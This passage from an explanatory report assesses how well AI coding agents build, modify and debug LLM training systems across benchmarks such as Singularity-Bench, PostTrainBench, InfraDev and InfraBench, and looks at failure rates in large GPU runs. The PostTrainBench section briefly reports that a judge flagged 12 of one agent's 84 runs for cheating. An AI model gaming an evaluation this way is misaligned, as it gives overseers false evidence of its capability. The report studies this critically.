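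The three leading agents also dealt with a problem that RadixArk's engineers warn about, a mismatch between the software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them. They found that the two programs' probabilities for the same token typically differed by about 4 to 7%. Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 corrected for this by weighting each token by the ratio of the two probabilities, up to a maximum. GPT-6.1 Sol discarded an update if the mismatch was too large.

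Opus 5.5 also organised its four chips well, using three to generate attempts and one to train the model. One chip was enough for training because Opus 5.5 updated only 1.5 billion of the model's 29.9 billion parameters. At 16 bytes each, training all of them would take about 478 GB of memory. Training 1.5 billion takes about 24 GB, plus 57 GB to hold the rest in 16-bit form. Sending the updated parameters to the other chips took about 0.8 seconds, compared with about 21 seconds for Opus 5, which trained every parameter.

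Opus 5.5 worked similarly on all three tasks. It measured the hardware or the starting model before settling on a design, and it got a complete version running early. Its main pre-training run began after 44 minutes and its main mid-training run after 1.2 hours. It also decided in advance how to choose among saved models. Zhou and colleagues identified these practices by reading its records after they knew it had won, so they can't say how much each one helped.

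### What an index of 1.25 means

To summarise the results, Zhou and colleagues divide each agent's score by the baseline's and average over six tasks. They turn the ratio upside down for perplexity and count a failed task as zero. The three tasks that don't involve training are to build an engine that serves a large model to users, write a coding harness, and share 16 chips among 28 models. For Opus 5.5, the calculation is:

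| Task | Opus 5.5 | Baseline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 12.77 | 14.171 | 1.110 |
| Mid-training | 0.319 | 0.175 | 1.823 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.533 | 0.5388 | 0.989 |
| Serving engine | 11.52 | 8.18 | 1.408 |
| Coding harness | 0.468 | 0.4375 | 1.070 |
| Sharing chips | 0.510 | 0.4599 | 1.109 |
| **Average** | | | **1.251** |

On the three training tasks alone, Opus 5.5's average is (1.110 + 1.823 + 0.989) ÷ 3, or about 1.31. Most of the lead comes from mid-training, where the baseline was weakest, and the average for the other two tasks is 1.05. The 1.31 average therefore doesn't mean that Opus 5.5 is 31% better than human engineers at building training systems.

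The ratios can also make weak agents look stronger than they are. Submitting the untrained GLM-4.7-Flash unchanged would score 0.71 on reinforcement learning, if the rules allowed it. GLM 5.3 in Claude Code scored 0.76 on that task with only about a sixth of the improvement that Miles achieved.

Some agents score higher when the index covers only the training tasks. Opus 5 scores 0.80 on all six tasks, mainly because its serving engine was slow, but 1.07 on the training tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol rises from 0.97 to 1.02. The best open-weight agent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Codex, scores 0.84 on the training tasks. Open-weight performance could matter after a long pause in training, because these models have been copied so widely that they are the most likely to survive.

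Each agent had only one run per task, and a second attempt at the training tasks might go noticeably better or worse. When Zhou and colleagues ran Opus 5.5 on the serving task at five levels of reasoning effort, it beat the baseline at medium and the top two levels, but not at low or high. They attribute these differences to design choices and time spent rather than to effort itself.

### PostTrainBench and a tougher comparison

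Agents look much weaker on *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), another test of building a training system. It gave agents a small pre-trained model, one H100 chip and ten hours to improve the model's score on a particular benchmark. The agents had internet access but no starter code or data. The test covered all 28 combinations of four models and seven benchmarks.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, averaged 23.2%. The models scored 7.5% before training, and the official versions that their developers had post-trained scored 51.1%. The average gives each test a weight of:

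weight = 1 ÷ (official score − untrained score)

With these weights, the share of the overall gap that an agent closes equals its average share across the seven tests. Opus 4.6 closed 36% of the overall gap. It closed 89% of the gap on function calling, in which the model writes a correct request to a software tool, but only 12% on competition mathematics and 9% on creative writing.

Some of this improvement probably came from getting the format right. When Rank and colleagues showed the untrained models a few examples in the prompt, their average rose to 18.1%. Agents did beat the official models in a few cases, such as 89% against 67% on function calling with Google's Gemma-3-4B. But they relied overwhelmingly on supervised fine-tuning, and only Claude models tried reinforcement learning. Many agents stopped hours before the time limit. An automatic judge also flagged 12 of Opus 4.6's 84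 runs for cheating, and a flagged run counts as no improvement.

Newer agents score higher. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex raised the score of Qwen3-4B, one of the four models, from 4.5% to 36.5%. The official version scored 44.8%, so the agent closed 79% of the gap. This isn't strictly comparable with the figure for Opus 4.6, which covers all four models. Writing is still a weakness, with GPT-5.6 Sol's model scoring 13.6% on the writing test and the official version 49.2%. According to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), several recent systems also improved results with better harnesses, which give the agent a more structured way to plan, prepare data and evaluate its work.

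Agents trail on PostTrainBench but not on Singularity-Bench partly because the baselines differ. Official post-training takes thousands of GPU-hours and a PostTrainBench agent has ten, whereas Zhou and colleagues give both sides the same hardware on Singularity-Bench. However, a PostTrainBench agent can train a model for a single test, while an official model has to perform well on a wide range of tasks. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page describes the combined score as a measure of broad post-training competence. That is a fair description of the agent, which has to handle 28 combinations, but none of the models it produces needs to be broadly competent.

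### Whether an agent could replace the human-built software

For a run of this size, Opus 5.5's results support Zhou and colleagues' view that an agent could replace the human-built software. Someone who needed a small language model and had no training software could reasonably have given the job to Opus 5.5. The paper's extensive work on evaluation integrity makes it less likely that the scores come from cheating.

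The comparison is harder on the agents in one way, because they had to write and debug their software within the twelve hours, while the baselines could spend that time training. It is easier on them in other ways. For example, the researchers adapted the reinforcement-learning baseline from a recipe for eight H200 chips to run on four GB300s, and they changed its harness and turned off one part of its training objective to match the rules for agents. Singularity-Bench has no human comparison group like the experts METR recruited for RE-Bench, so it can't show whether engineers would have done better in the same twelve hours.

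It is also unclear how much the agents invented. They had no internet access, but Megatron-LM, Miles and nanoGPT are all public, and a model may remember much of their code. This matters less for rebuilding a lost pipeline than for testing the agents' ability, because a surviving model that remembers how to write a training loop is still useful. Memory would help much less with a company's private methods.

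The test falls short of the claim mainly in scale. Megatron-LM can spread many kinds of models over thousands of chips, and other people can maintain and extend it. An agent's program only has to train one model once, on one machine. It can do what Megatron-LM did in that run and still not be able to replace it in general use. Megatron-LM's code is also harder to change, and it has to cope with faults that occur only on large clusters. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are smaller than those in real AI development.

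Agents can write much larger programs when they have a reliable way to check them. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks, for just under $20,000 in model fees. A compiler turns source code into a program that a computer can run. This one could build the Linux kernel and passed 99% of most compiler test suites. At first, the agents got stuck on the kernel because they all kept finding and fixing the same bug. Carlini solved this by writing a test that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only some files with Claude's. If the result failed, the fault had to involve those files. A team rebuilding a training system would have no such reference unless some working version had survived. Even with GCC as a reference, Claude's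 compiler produced slower programs than GCC does with all its optimisations turned off, and by the end, new features often broke old ones.

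## Changing a production training framework

Engineers who maintain a production framework have to add features without breaking existing ones, which Carlini's agents often failed to do by the end of their project. To test agents on this kind of work, Deng and colleagues asked six models to make 36 large changes that developers had already made to three frameworks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, got 14 (38.9%) fully right. That looks much worse than the best results on systems that agents wrote themselves. Some of the difference arises because the tests used different models and researchers marked some more strictly than others, but making a precise change to a large framework also seems harder for agents than writing a small new program.

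### Why a change is harder than a new program

An agent that writes a small training program decides how every part works, so the parts only have to work together. In a framework, new code has to work with everything that already uses the part it changes. If an engineer adds an input to a function or changes the order of its results, all the code that calls the function has to change too.

A framework also keeps state, which is information carried from one training step to the next in caches, counters and buffers. A function can return the right answer on its first call but leave a counter wrong, so the error appears only on the second or thousandth call.

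The change must also work for users who combine data, pipeline and tensor parallelism in different ways and turn different options on or off. Ten independent on-off options give 1,024 combinations, far more than anyone tests.

Human developers make mistakes here too. *TTrace* (2025), which presents a tool for finding errors in distributed training, reproduced 11 past bugs that had silently made training go wrong in Megatron-LM and Transformer Engine, an NVIDIA library. It then tested the latest stable releases under many combinations of parallelism and found three more. In some of the bugs, chips exchanged results in the wrong order or not at all. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, 2025) studied 308 bugs that developers had fixed in Megatron-LM and two similar frameworks. One of the main causes was API misuse, or calling another piece of code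 incorrectly.

### The 36 changes

Deng and colleagues started from 21,389 changes that developers had merged into the three frameworks between January 2025 and September 2026. They kept those that altered at least 1,000 lines and added new tests, then hand-picked the ones that affected core functions. This left 36 changes: 19 to Megatron-LM, ten to vLLM and seven to verl, a framework for reinforcement learning. Of these, 19 add a feature and 15 reduce the time, memory or communication needed. The average change covers 1,818 lines in 17.4 files.

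The agent doesn't see the tests. When it finishes, the graders apply its patch (the edits it made) to a clean copy of the old framework and run two groups of tests. The developers wrote the official tests for the change, and the hidden tests are new.

Routine changes to these frameworks are usually much smaller, so the resolved rate doesn't measure how often an agent would succeed at them.

### Building tests from wrong patches

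The official tests are weak. For 24 of the 36 changes, no official test checks a numerical result. Of the 15 changes meant to save resources, 13 have no official test of whether they do.

Deng and colleagues therefore had an AI agent write the hidden tests, as follows:

1. The agent summarises what the change promises to do.
2. It writes several patches that are wrong on purpose. Each has to pass the official tests while breaking one of the promises.
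3. It writes new tests for the promises that the official tests leave unchecked.
4. A program runs the new tests. The developers' own patch has to pass them three times in a row. The unchanged framework has to fail every one, and so do all the wrong patches and a "hollow" patch, in which the new functions exist but only raise errors.
5. The agent revises whatever gave the wrong result, and the program checks everything again.

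For example, one verl change sped up updates to the generation engines by having the trainer send only the numbers that had changed since the last step. One of the wrong patches sends 65,536 numbers when only 655 have changed. The engines would still end up with the right parameters, so the patch would pass a test that checked only the result. The hidden test counts the numbers sent, so the patch fails.

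Some tests compare a calculation's result with a correct answer, which may come from an older part of the framework or from repeating the calculation slowly, with plain loops and high precision. Other tests check a property that must hold, such as that processing the data in larger or smaller chunks doesn't change the output.

This method makes the hidden tests good at rejecting wrong patches, but it can't guarantee that they accept every correct one, because the developers' patch is the only correct solution in the check. A correct solution written differently could fail a hidden test for reasons unrelated to its quality.

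### Rewriting the description to match

Tests call the new code by name, but the descriptions that developers write for one another often omit those names, so a second AI agent rewrites each description. The agent states what the change must do and gives the name and inputs of everything the tests call. It leaves out how to make the change, including the algorithms, formulas and numerical tolerances. One automatic check rejects descriptions that omit a necessary name, and another rejects those that give away part of the solution.

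Deng and colleagues tested GPT-6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro on the 19 Megatron-LM tasks using the original descriptions, and neither model resolved any. With the rewritten descriptions, GPT-6 Sol resolved ten and DeepSeek V4 Pro resolved eight.

The score of zero is weak evidence of the two models' skill, because a human engineer couldn't have guessed the missing names either. But the rewritten descriptions make the work easier in one way than it was for the developers, who had to decide what the new functions should be and how other code would use them.

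### Most tests passed, most tasks failed

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex, and the four open models ran in a harness called OpenCode. The number of tasks that each model resolved was:

| Model | Megatron-LM (19) | verl (7) | vLLM (10) | All 36 | Average share of tests passed | Average minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 | 3 | 1 | 14 (38.9%) | 78.8% | 44 |
| HY4 preview | 8 | 4 | 1 | 13 (36.1%) | 83.3% | 118 |
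| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 2 | 1 | 11 (30.6%) | 78.6% | 74 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 2 | 1 | 11 (30.6%) | 74.3% | 94 |
| Kimi K3 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 11 (30.6%) | 75.8% | 136 |
| GLM 5.3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 (25.0%) | 76.7% | 137 |

The vLLM tasks, which involve running models rather than training them, lower the totals a lot. GPT-6 Sol resolved 13 of the 26 other tasks. The vLLM tasks are still relevant to training because reinforcement learning needs software like vLLM to generate attempts.

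Every model passed about three-quarters of the tests or more, but a single failed test is enough to fail a task. If a task had ten independent tests and an agent had an 80% chance of passing each, it would pass all ten only 11% of the time. *MLOps-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern in 212 changes to 31 public machine-learning code bases. Its best agent passed 68.7% of the tests but solved 31.2% of the tasks.

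A patch that passes most of its tests may still save an engineer a lot of work if the engineer can find what is wrong with it, but the official tests often wouldn't show that. Of the 216 patches that the six models submitted, 102 passed every official test, and 33 of those failed the hidden tests. The problem was worst on verl, where 17 of the 35 patches that passed the official tests failed the hidden ones. GPT-6 Sol passed the official tests on all seven verl tasks but resolved only three.

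If these frameworks were still available after a long pause in training, their official tests would be too. A team that relied only on those tests would accept many faulty changes. GPT-6 Sol costs about $5 a task, so the team could afford many attempts at each change, but it would need better tests to tell which attempts were correct.

### Code that doesn't fit its surroundings

To find out what went wrong, Deng and colleagues examined 1,754 failed tests from the five models other than GPT-6 Sol. This table shows how many of the models' submissions had each kind of error, and one submission can have several.

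| Error | Megatron-LM (95 submissions) | verl (35) | vLLM (50) | All (180) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code crashes or doesn't match the code that calls it | 19 | 10 | 19 | 48 |
| Data has the wrong shape, layout or number format | 8 | 4 | 10 | 22 |
| State is wrong | 10 | 8 | 17 | 35 |
| Algorithm is wrong | 7 | 6 | 11 | 24 |
| Promised saving is missing | 14 | 1 | 2 | 17 |
| Code fails only under a particular condition | 9 | 0 | 26 | 35 |

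The errors in the first three rows, which the paper calls structural, are the most common and affect 85 submissions, almost half. Even a typo in a file that many modules share may stop the test suite from loading, and the patch then fails every test. The task description included a warning about this and an instruction to load each edited file before finishing.

State errors are harder to notice. In 15 of the 35 submissions with a state error, only the hidden tests caught it, because official tests tend to check the result of a single call and not the state after the call.

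Most models shared about two-thirds of the errors. That could mean current models have the same weaknesses. It could also mean some descriptions were unclear or some hidden tests too narrow, since either fault would make every model fail in the same way.

### Wrong mathematics

All 24 of the agents' submissions with a numerical error used a wrong algorithm, and none failed on precision alone. Deng and colleagues had expected numerical precision to cause trouble. In their experience as developers, getting the algorithm right is relatively easy and matching the exact numbers is hard.

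In one Megatron-LM task, the agent had to add a form of attention in which a component called an indexer selects the earlier tokens that matter most. The indexer has its own loss, which should have been 0 in one test. One patch produced a loss of 19.95, far too large to be a rounding error.

Another mistake of this kind is summing the gradients from several copies of a model instead of averaging them. With eight copies, every gradient would be eight times too large. If the run used Adam, the loss might still look almost normal, because Adam divides each update by the size of recent gradients, which cancels most of the extra factor.

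### Errors that appear only with CUDA graphs

Normally, a Python program on the CPU launches GPU kernels one at a time, which is called eager mode. If the kernels are short, the GPU spends much of its time waiting for the next launch. A CUDA graph avoids this wait by recording a sequence of kernels once and then replaying it with a single command.

During a replay, the GPU repeats the recorded kernels but the Python code around them doesn't run, so any decision the code made during recording stays fixed. NVIDIA's *Numerical Errors*, a guide for programmers, describes a function that adds two numbers on even-numbered steps and subtracts them on odd ones. If the program records the function on step 3, every later replay subtracts. In another example, a counter that reached 4 during recording stays at 4.

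The learning rate can freeze in the same way. If the program passes it to the GPU as an ordinary Python number, the replay keeps using the old value. The run continues without an error message, and the engineer may notice only that the model is learning badly.

CUDA graphs also multiply the conditions a change has to work under. NVIDIA's *CUDA Graph* lists three ways to use them when training with Megatron-LM. Two record each layer or chosen parts of it, and the third records the whole training step except the optimizer. Normally none of them can record the computation inside a model's experts, because the number of tokens sent to each expert varies. Recording a full step is difficult for experienced engineers too. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 405B*, a guide to training that model, calls this "extremely challenging in practice", partly because the training software has so many layers.

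Four of the 36 tasks depend on CUDA graphs. On those tasks, 60% of submissions had an error that appeared only under a particular condition, compared with 15% on the other tasks. None of these errors on the four tasks appeared in eager mode, which is the default, so code that an agent tested only in that mode would have seemed to work.

### What the agents checked

Agents wrote their own tests in 94 of the 103 runs for which Deng and colleagues had detailed records, with 5,532 individual checks in total. Of these checks, 56% tested whether the code gave the right result, 28% tested its structure, and fewer than 2% measured memory, time or communication. Eleven of these runs failed a hidden test of resource use, and the agent had written a check of that kind in only one of them.

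This omission is strange when the change is meant to save memory. But the developers' official tests rarely check resource use either, so the agents may have been following the example of the surrounding code. The developers probably measured the savings separately before merging their changes, and an agent could do the same.

### Written guidance

Deng and colleagues turned these findings into a skill, a set of written instructions that an agent can consult while it works. It contains no answers to particular tasks. The main advice is to:

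- find every piece of code that calls a function before altering it, and call anything with state several times when testing it
- write each new formula in a few lines of plain code and compare the results on small inputs
- measure memory, time or communication before and after any change meant to reduce it, and repeat the tests with CUDA graphs on

With the skill, GPT-5.6 Sol resolved ten of the Megatron-LM tasks (52.6%), up from eight (42.1%). Each task had only one run, so the increase could easily be chance. The researchers also wrote the skill's advice after studying failures on the same tasks, including GPT-5.6 Sol's own, so it might help less on new ones. They suspected that OpenAI's service had been running a degraded version of GPT-5.6 Sol around the time of their tests, so the model may not have been in the same condition for both scores.

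The advice is still sensible, and trying it takes almost no effort. Some projects already keep such instructions next to their code. NVIDIA's *CUDA Graphs*, part of the documentation for the training library Megatron Bridge, refers readers to a skill file on the subject. verl-omni's *Editing Agent Instructions* explains how to write such guidance, with rules taken from verl, which took them from vLLM. It recommends adding an instruction only if agents would go wrong without it, and checking that they follow it. Teams rebuilding a pipeline from public code would get this guidance too.

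### How much the test's limits explain

GPT-6 Sol stopped after 44 minutes on average, so the 150-minute time limit doesn't explain its failures. The limit may have held back some of the other models. On the Megatron-LM tasks, GLM 5.3 averaged 149.5 minutes and Kimi K3 averaged 148.1, so most of their runs probably hit the limit.

The ranking is unreliable because each model attempted each task only once and only five tasks separate the best model from the worst. The single attempts are unlikely to explain why scores were low overall, since none of the six models resolved more than 14 tasks.

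Deng and colleagues compared the agents' work with the developers' finished code, which the developers had as long as they needed to write and correct. No human engineers attempted the tasks. An engineer would have to write about 12 lines a minute to produce an average change in the time allowed, and would almost certainly do worse than the agents. The resolved rate of 38.9% therefore measures how often an agent's first complete attempt is as good as the developers' finished code, at least on the points that the tests cover. It doesn't show that agents are worse engineers than people with the same deadline.

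The choice of models matters most when comparing these results with those for building new systems. InfraDev did not test GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the best results on Singularity-Bench. Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, the only models in both tests, mostly fell short of the human-built software on Singularity-Bench too, so their results give no clear sign that writing new code is easier than changing existing code. Opus 5.5 or Astra would probably resolve more than 14 of the InfraDev tasks, but it is hard to say how many more.

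The two benchmarks also treat bugs differently. On Singularity-Bench, a training system can contain mistakes and still score well if it produces a good model. For example, GLM 5.3's text-generation bug didn't affect its perplexity score. On InfraDev, one bug like that would mean failing the whole task.

### Whether new code is really easier

A fairer comparison would use the same model for both kinds of work, and Φ-Bench comes closest to this. In that benchmark, Claude Opus 5 did far better at speeding up complete systems than at coding tasks that span several files. The coding tasks had less favourable rules, but the gap is wide enough that the difference in the type of work probably explains part of it.

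The errors on InfraDev also suggest that the existing code is part of the difficulty. In Megatron-LM, an agent has to work out how its code must fit with dozens of functions it didn't write. In a new program, an agent can still write functions that are incompatible with each other, but it wrote all of them and can change any of them.

However, agents don't always struggle with old code. Astra sped up most of the production recipes in RSIBench-Infra, where agents could leave code they didn't understand unchanged and check their work against a working program. An InfraDev agent has to complete a specific change in full, often with nothing to check it against.

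New programs can also be hard to write if they are large and have to meet exact requirements. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) examines three programs that an agent had to build from scratch: a compiler for the Solidity programming language, a tool that compresses web-page styles and a viewer for comparing files. A single agent passed only about half of the hidden tests for each. The researchers picked these programs because they were hard, so the result isn't typical, but it suggests that a task's size and strictness matter at least as much as whether the code is new.

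A team that needed to train only one model on one cluster could therefore avoid some of these problems by having an agent write a smaller framework. It would support only one way of splitting the model and could leave out CUDA graphs, though training would then be slower. But the team would also lose the fixes that Megatron-LM's developers have made over the years, and would have to rediscover any faults that appear only on large clusters.

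## Running and debugging training on thousands of chips

Large training runs break down every few hours, and there is less evidence about how well AI systems handle these failures than about any other part of the engineers' job. Current models are good at finding bugs when given the code and records. GPT-6 Astra, for example, solved 78% of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's research. But no public test appears to involve a run on thousands of chips, where some faults are hard to reproduce and every experiment is expensive.

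### How often large runs stop

The chips in a distributed run need each other's results at every step, so one failure usually stops them all. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on training a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 GPUs, explains that a single failed GPU meant restarting the whole job.

Failures become more frequent as the number of chips grows. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* counts 466 interruptions over 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, of which 419 were unexpected:

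54 × 24 hours ÷ 419 = one every 3.1 hours

With 100,000 GPUs and the same rate per chip, the time between interruptions would be:

3.1 hours × 16,384 ÷ 100,000 = 0.51 hours, or about 30 minutes

The failure rate per chip varies a lot between runs, though. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a 1,024-GPU job at Meta. At that rate per chip, the Llama 3 run would have stopped every half hour instead of every three hours.

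More examples come from *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, and *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), which describes a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. The last two columns of this table are calculations from the reported rates, assuming eight GPUs per server for the largest job:

| Run | GPUs | Reported rate | GPU-hours per interruption | Interval at 100,000 GPUs |
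|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, Meta | 992 | Over 40 in two weeks | Under 8,300 | Under 5 minutes |
| Job cited in *TrainMover*, Meta | 1,024 | One every 7.9 hours | 8,100 | 5 minutes |
| Acme | Over 1,000 | One every 1 to 2 days | 24,000 to 48,000 | 14 to 29 minutes |
| BLOOM | 384 | 1 to 2 GPU failures a week | 32,000 to 65,000 | 19 to 39 minutes |
| Llama 3, Meta | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 51,000 | 30 minutes |
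| Recurring job | About 32,000 | 2.3 per 1,000 servers a day | 83,000 | 50 minutes |

Some of this variation comes from different chips, different rules for what counts as an interruption, and how experienced the team is. Faulty GPU computation was once the leading cause of interruptions in the 32,000-GPU job, but it fell to fourth after engineers addressed particular faults and quickly isolated malfunctioning GPUs. A team without that experience would probably have more interruptions per chip.

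Meta's run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, so it lost at most 5.4 of its 54 days, or about 17 minutes for each of the 466 interruptions. If a run on 100,000 GPUs lost 17 minutes every half hour, it would waste more than half its time. Engineers working at that scale need faster ways to recover.

### What goes wrong

About 78% of the unexpected interruptions in the Llama 3 run had confirmed or suspected hardware causes. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) attributes 30.1% of the interruptions to GPU failures and 17.2% to failures of the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory.

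A chip that fails outright is the easiest problem to deal with. The K2 team kept four spare servers alongside the 60 in use. When a server failed, they replaced it with a spare and restarted from the latest checkpoint. Other faults leave fewer clues:

| Fault | What engineers see | How they can trace it |
|---|---|---|
| Failed chip | The run stops, usually with an error | Check the server that reported the error |
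| Slow server | Every step takes longer | Compare how long each server takes |
| Network fault | Chips wait for data that arrives late or never | Test the links between the stalled servers |
| Silent data corruption | The loss jumps, or the model does badly in an evaluation | Work back from the bad values to a server |
| Loss spike | The loss suddenly rises | Train on the same batches again from a checkpoint |
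| Silent software error | The model learns badly, or nothing looks wrong | Compare results with a simpler program |

A slow server delays the whole cluster because the other servers have to wait for it. If one of 2,048 servers takes 20% longer to do its calculations, every training step can take almost 20% longer. One possible cause is heat, which makes GPUs slow down. Llama 3's training speed varied by 1 to 2% over the day because of higher midday temperatures.

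Some problems come from the cluster as a whole, so an engineer testing the same program on one server would not notice them. For example, when tens of thousands of GPUs pause for a checkpoint and restart together, the data centre's power consumption swings sharply.

A loss spike can come from unusual data, too high a learning rate, numbers too large for their format, or a faulty chip. To help narrow down the cause, engineers can go back to a checkpoint and train on the same batches with different servers. If the spike returns, the data or the training recipe is probably responsible; otherwise, the hardware is more likely.

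Automatic monitoring catches only some of these faults. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* describes ByteRobust, a system at ByteDance that looks for fivefold jumps in the loss or the gradient norm. By the time such a jump appears, bad values have already affected training, and smaller errors may not trigger an alarm.

The paper also cites 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 implicit ones, which gave no clear error message, over three months at ByteDance. It links these figures to a system of 9,600 GPUs that spent 97% of its time on useful training. A single job failing every three minutes could hardly have reached 97%, so the counts probably cover many jobs. If so, the share of failures that were implicit, about 13%, is more useful than the total.

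### From a bad value to a faulty server

In silent data corruption, a chip produces a wrong result without reporting an error. Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to it, or one every nine days. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites a similar estimate from Google of one event every week or two during Gemini training. These figures can't include corruption that nobody noticed.

For example, numerical faults interrupted the 32,000-GPU job 37 times. In some cases, a calculation had produced NaN ("not a number"), the result of an invalid operation such as dividing zero by zero. In others, evaluations of the model had revealed silent corruption.

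Automatic checks could find and remove many faulty servers, but engineers often had to investigate these 37 interruptions by hand. They worked out which server had held the affected part of the model, ran diagnostic tools, and traced all the interruptions to seven servers. Finding the root causes took several hours to several days.

Llama 3 was trained on 2,048 servers holding 128 copies of the model. Each copy was split into 16 groups of layers, with one server per group. If the first NaN appears in the fifth group of layers in copy 77, an engineer has to examine only one server.

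The engineer has to find a NaN before the chips combine their gradients. Anything added to NaN is also NaN, so combining them spreads the invalid value to every copy of the model. A number that is wrong but valid is even harder to trace, because averaging it with gradients from 127 healthy copies can hide it.

The fault may also disappear when engineers test the server. *LLM-PRISM* warns that the heavy load of training can activate defects that a manufacturer's stress tests would miss. The seven servers caused an average of more than five interruptions each, which suggests that engineers often failed to identify a bad server the first time.

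### OpenAI's tests on its own problems

OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking describes OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a test of whether the company's models can diagnose 20 research and engineering problems from its own work. Each problem took a team at OpenAI more than a day to solve and delayed a major project by at least a day. Some affected the outcome of large training runs.

The model gets the code as it was at the time, along with logs and experiment data, and has to explain the root cause of a problem such as an unexpected drop in performance, a strange training metric or a subtle bug. The best score in the GPT-5.4 card was 8.33%, from the older GPT-5.2-Codex. Since 8.33% of 20 isn't a whole number, the score must be an average over several attempts. Five correct answers in 60 attempts would give that result.

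This result is weaker evidence than it seems that models in early 2026 couldn't do this work, because the test had a serious flaw. In the card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI explained that it had dropped the test partly because some problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions, but it did not say how many. If half were impossible, a score of 8.33% would mean about 17% on the rest, which is still low.

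The replacement, the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments that originally took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a further improvement to 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs.

The rise from 8.33% to 78.05% doesn't measure progress, because the two tests contain different problems. The bugs in the older test, which held up a major project for a day, were probably harder on average than those in the newer one. The Astra result is still impressive because it involves real bugs from private code, which makes it much less likely than on PaperBench that the system remembered public solutions.

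OpenAI judged that Astra was still below the level that would indicate "High" capability in AI self-improvement, a category the company equates with a strong mid-career research engineer. The test is also easier than running a large job because researchers have already found every bug in it, so the model usually knows that something is wrong. During a live run, engineers first have to notice the problem and decide whether it is serious enough to stop training.

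Six tasks do require the model to rediscover misbehaving models or faulty training environments without being told what to look for. OpenAI doesn't give a separate score for these tasks in the text or say how many chips the experiments used. Both tests are internal, so outside researchers can't check the problems or the grading.

### Repairing servers and storage

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a related skill, keeping general computing infrastructure working. Its 12 tasks include remotely restoring power to a server, repairing a storage system and correcting the settings of Slurm, a program that assigns jobs to the machines in a cluster. None of the tasks involves a training job.

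Agents had administrator access and typically 30 minutes per attempt. The team tested 18 combinations of model and harness, with three attempts at each task. Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code did best, with a perfect result in 28 of 36 attempts (77.8%) and at least one perfect result on 10 of the 12 tasks. The comparison included no OpenAI models and did not include Claude Opus 5.5.

Across all 18 combinations, the agents were better at getting a system working than at finishing the repair properly:

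| Kind of check | Passed |
|---|---|
| The system works again | 91.5% |
| The repair lasts, for example after a restart | 80.9% |
| The agent has cleaned up after the incident | 38.9% |

The cleanup figure is less alarming than it looks, because it comes from only two tasks and one common failure was leaving an incident marked as open. A repair that disappears when a server restarts would be a bigger problem than a wrong marker for a training run that restarts every few hours.

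Some of the other errors are relevant to training. In one storage task, a hidden setting could keep slowing a device's recovery even after the system looked healthy. An agent that left a similar setting in place on a training cluster might leave one slow server delaying all the others.

Agents also sometimes destroyed the evidence they needed. In 13 of the 18 combinations, the agent at least once opened a damaged database before saving the database's log of recent changes, which could cause the software to discard the log. Restarting a training run too soon could similarly erase the values that show which server produced the first error.

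Gao and colleagues name SREGym, ITBench and AIOpsLab as other tests of this kind of work. These also cover cloud services and general IT, so they have the same limitation as evidence about training, because an agent could be excellent at restoring a website without knowing why a model's gradients have suddenly grown.

### An agent on a single GPU

A tutorial from NVIDIA comes closer to operating a training run, but on only one GPU, an L40S with 48 GB of memory. The user asked Codex with GPT-5.5 for a short reinforcement-learning run with a small model that processes images and text. Codex installed the missing software, downloaded the model, moved large files to the right disk and fixed configuration problems until a training step finished. This took between 40 minutes and an hour.

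Codex next built a task in which the model counts coloured stars in a picture. It had five hours to improve the model's accuracy, which rose from 25.0% to 96.9%. The tutorial is about reinforcement learning, but the prompt for this part asked for supervised fine-tuning, which is simpler. Codex also implemented a reinforcement-learning algorithm from a paper and started a ten-hour training run to test it.

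Setting up unfamiliar software can take an engineer a day, so even the first part would be useful to a team rebuilding a pipeline. However, NVIDIA chose the example, and it makes both the GPU and the training software. A successful demonstration also doesn't show how often the agent would fail.

NVIDIA also gave the agent written instructions on where to store checkpoints and how to record its experiments, and a diary so that it could resume after losing its connection or filling its working memory. On a large cluster, local knowledge like this could include which servers have had problems before and which alarms engineers can safely ignore.

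### Why there are no tests on thousands of chips

The largest of RSIBench-Infra's production recipes use 32 chips. Cost is the main reason for not using many more. Running 16,384 GPUs for one day uses about 393,000 GPU-hours, compared with 1,800 for a full run of MLE-bench. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, a single one-day attempt by one agent would cost almost $800,000.

Even then, the agent might not encounter an interesting fault. Meta's run had a known case of silent data corruption about once every nine days. Waiting that long for one case on the same cluster would use 3.5 million GPU-hours, more than all of Beam's pre-training.

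Researchers could create faults on purpose, as Gao and colleagues did on small clusters. They could disconnect a cable, slow down a server or change a few numbers in a calculation. This would make the test cheaper and give every agent the same problem. But a deliberate fault may be easier to find than a chip that makes mistakes only when it is hot and busy, and some faults would still require a large cluster.

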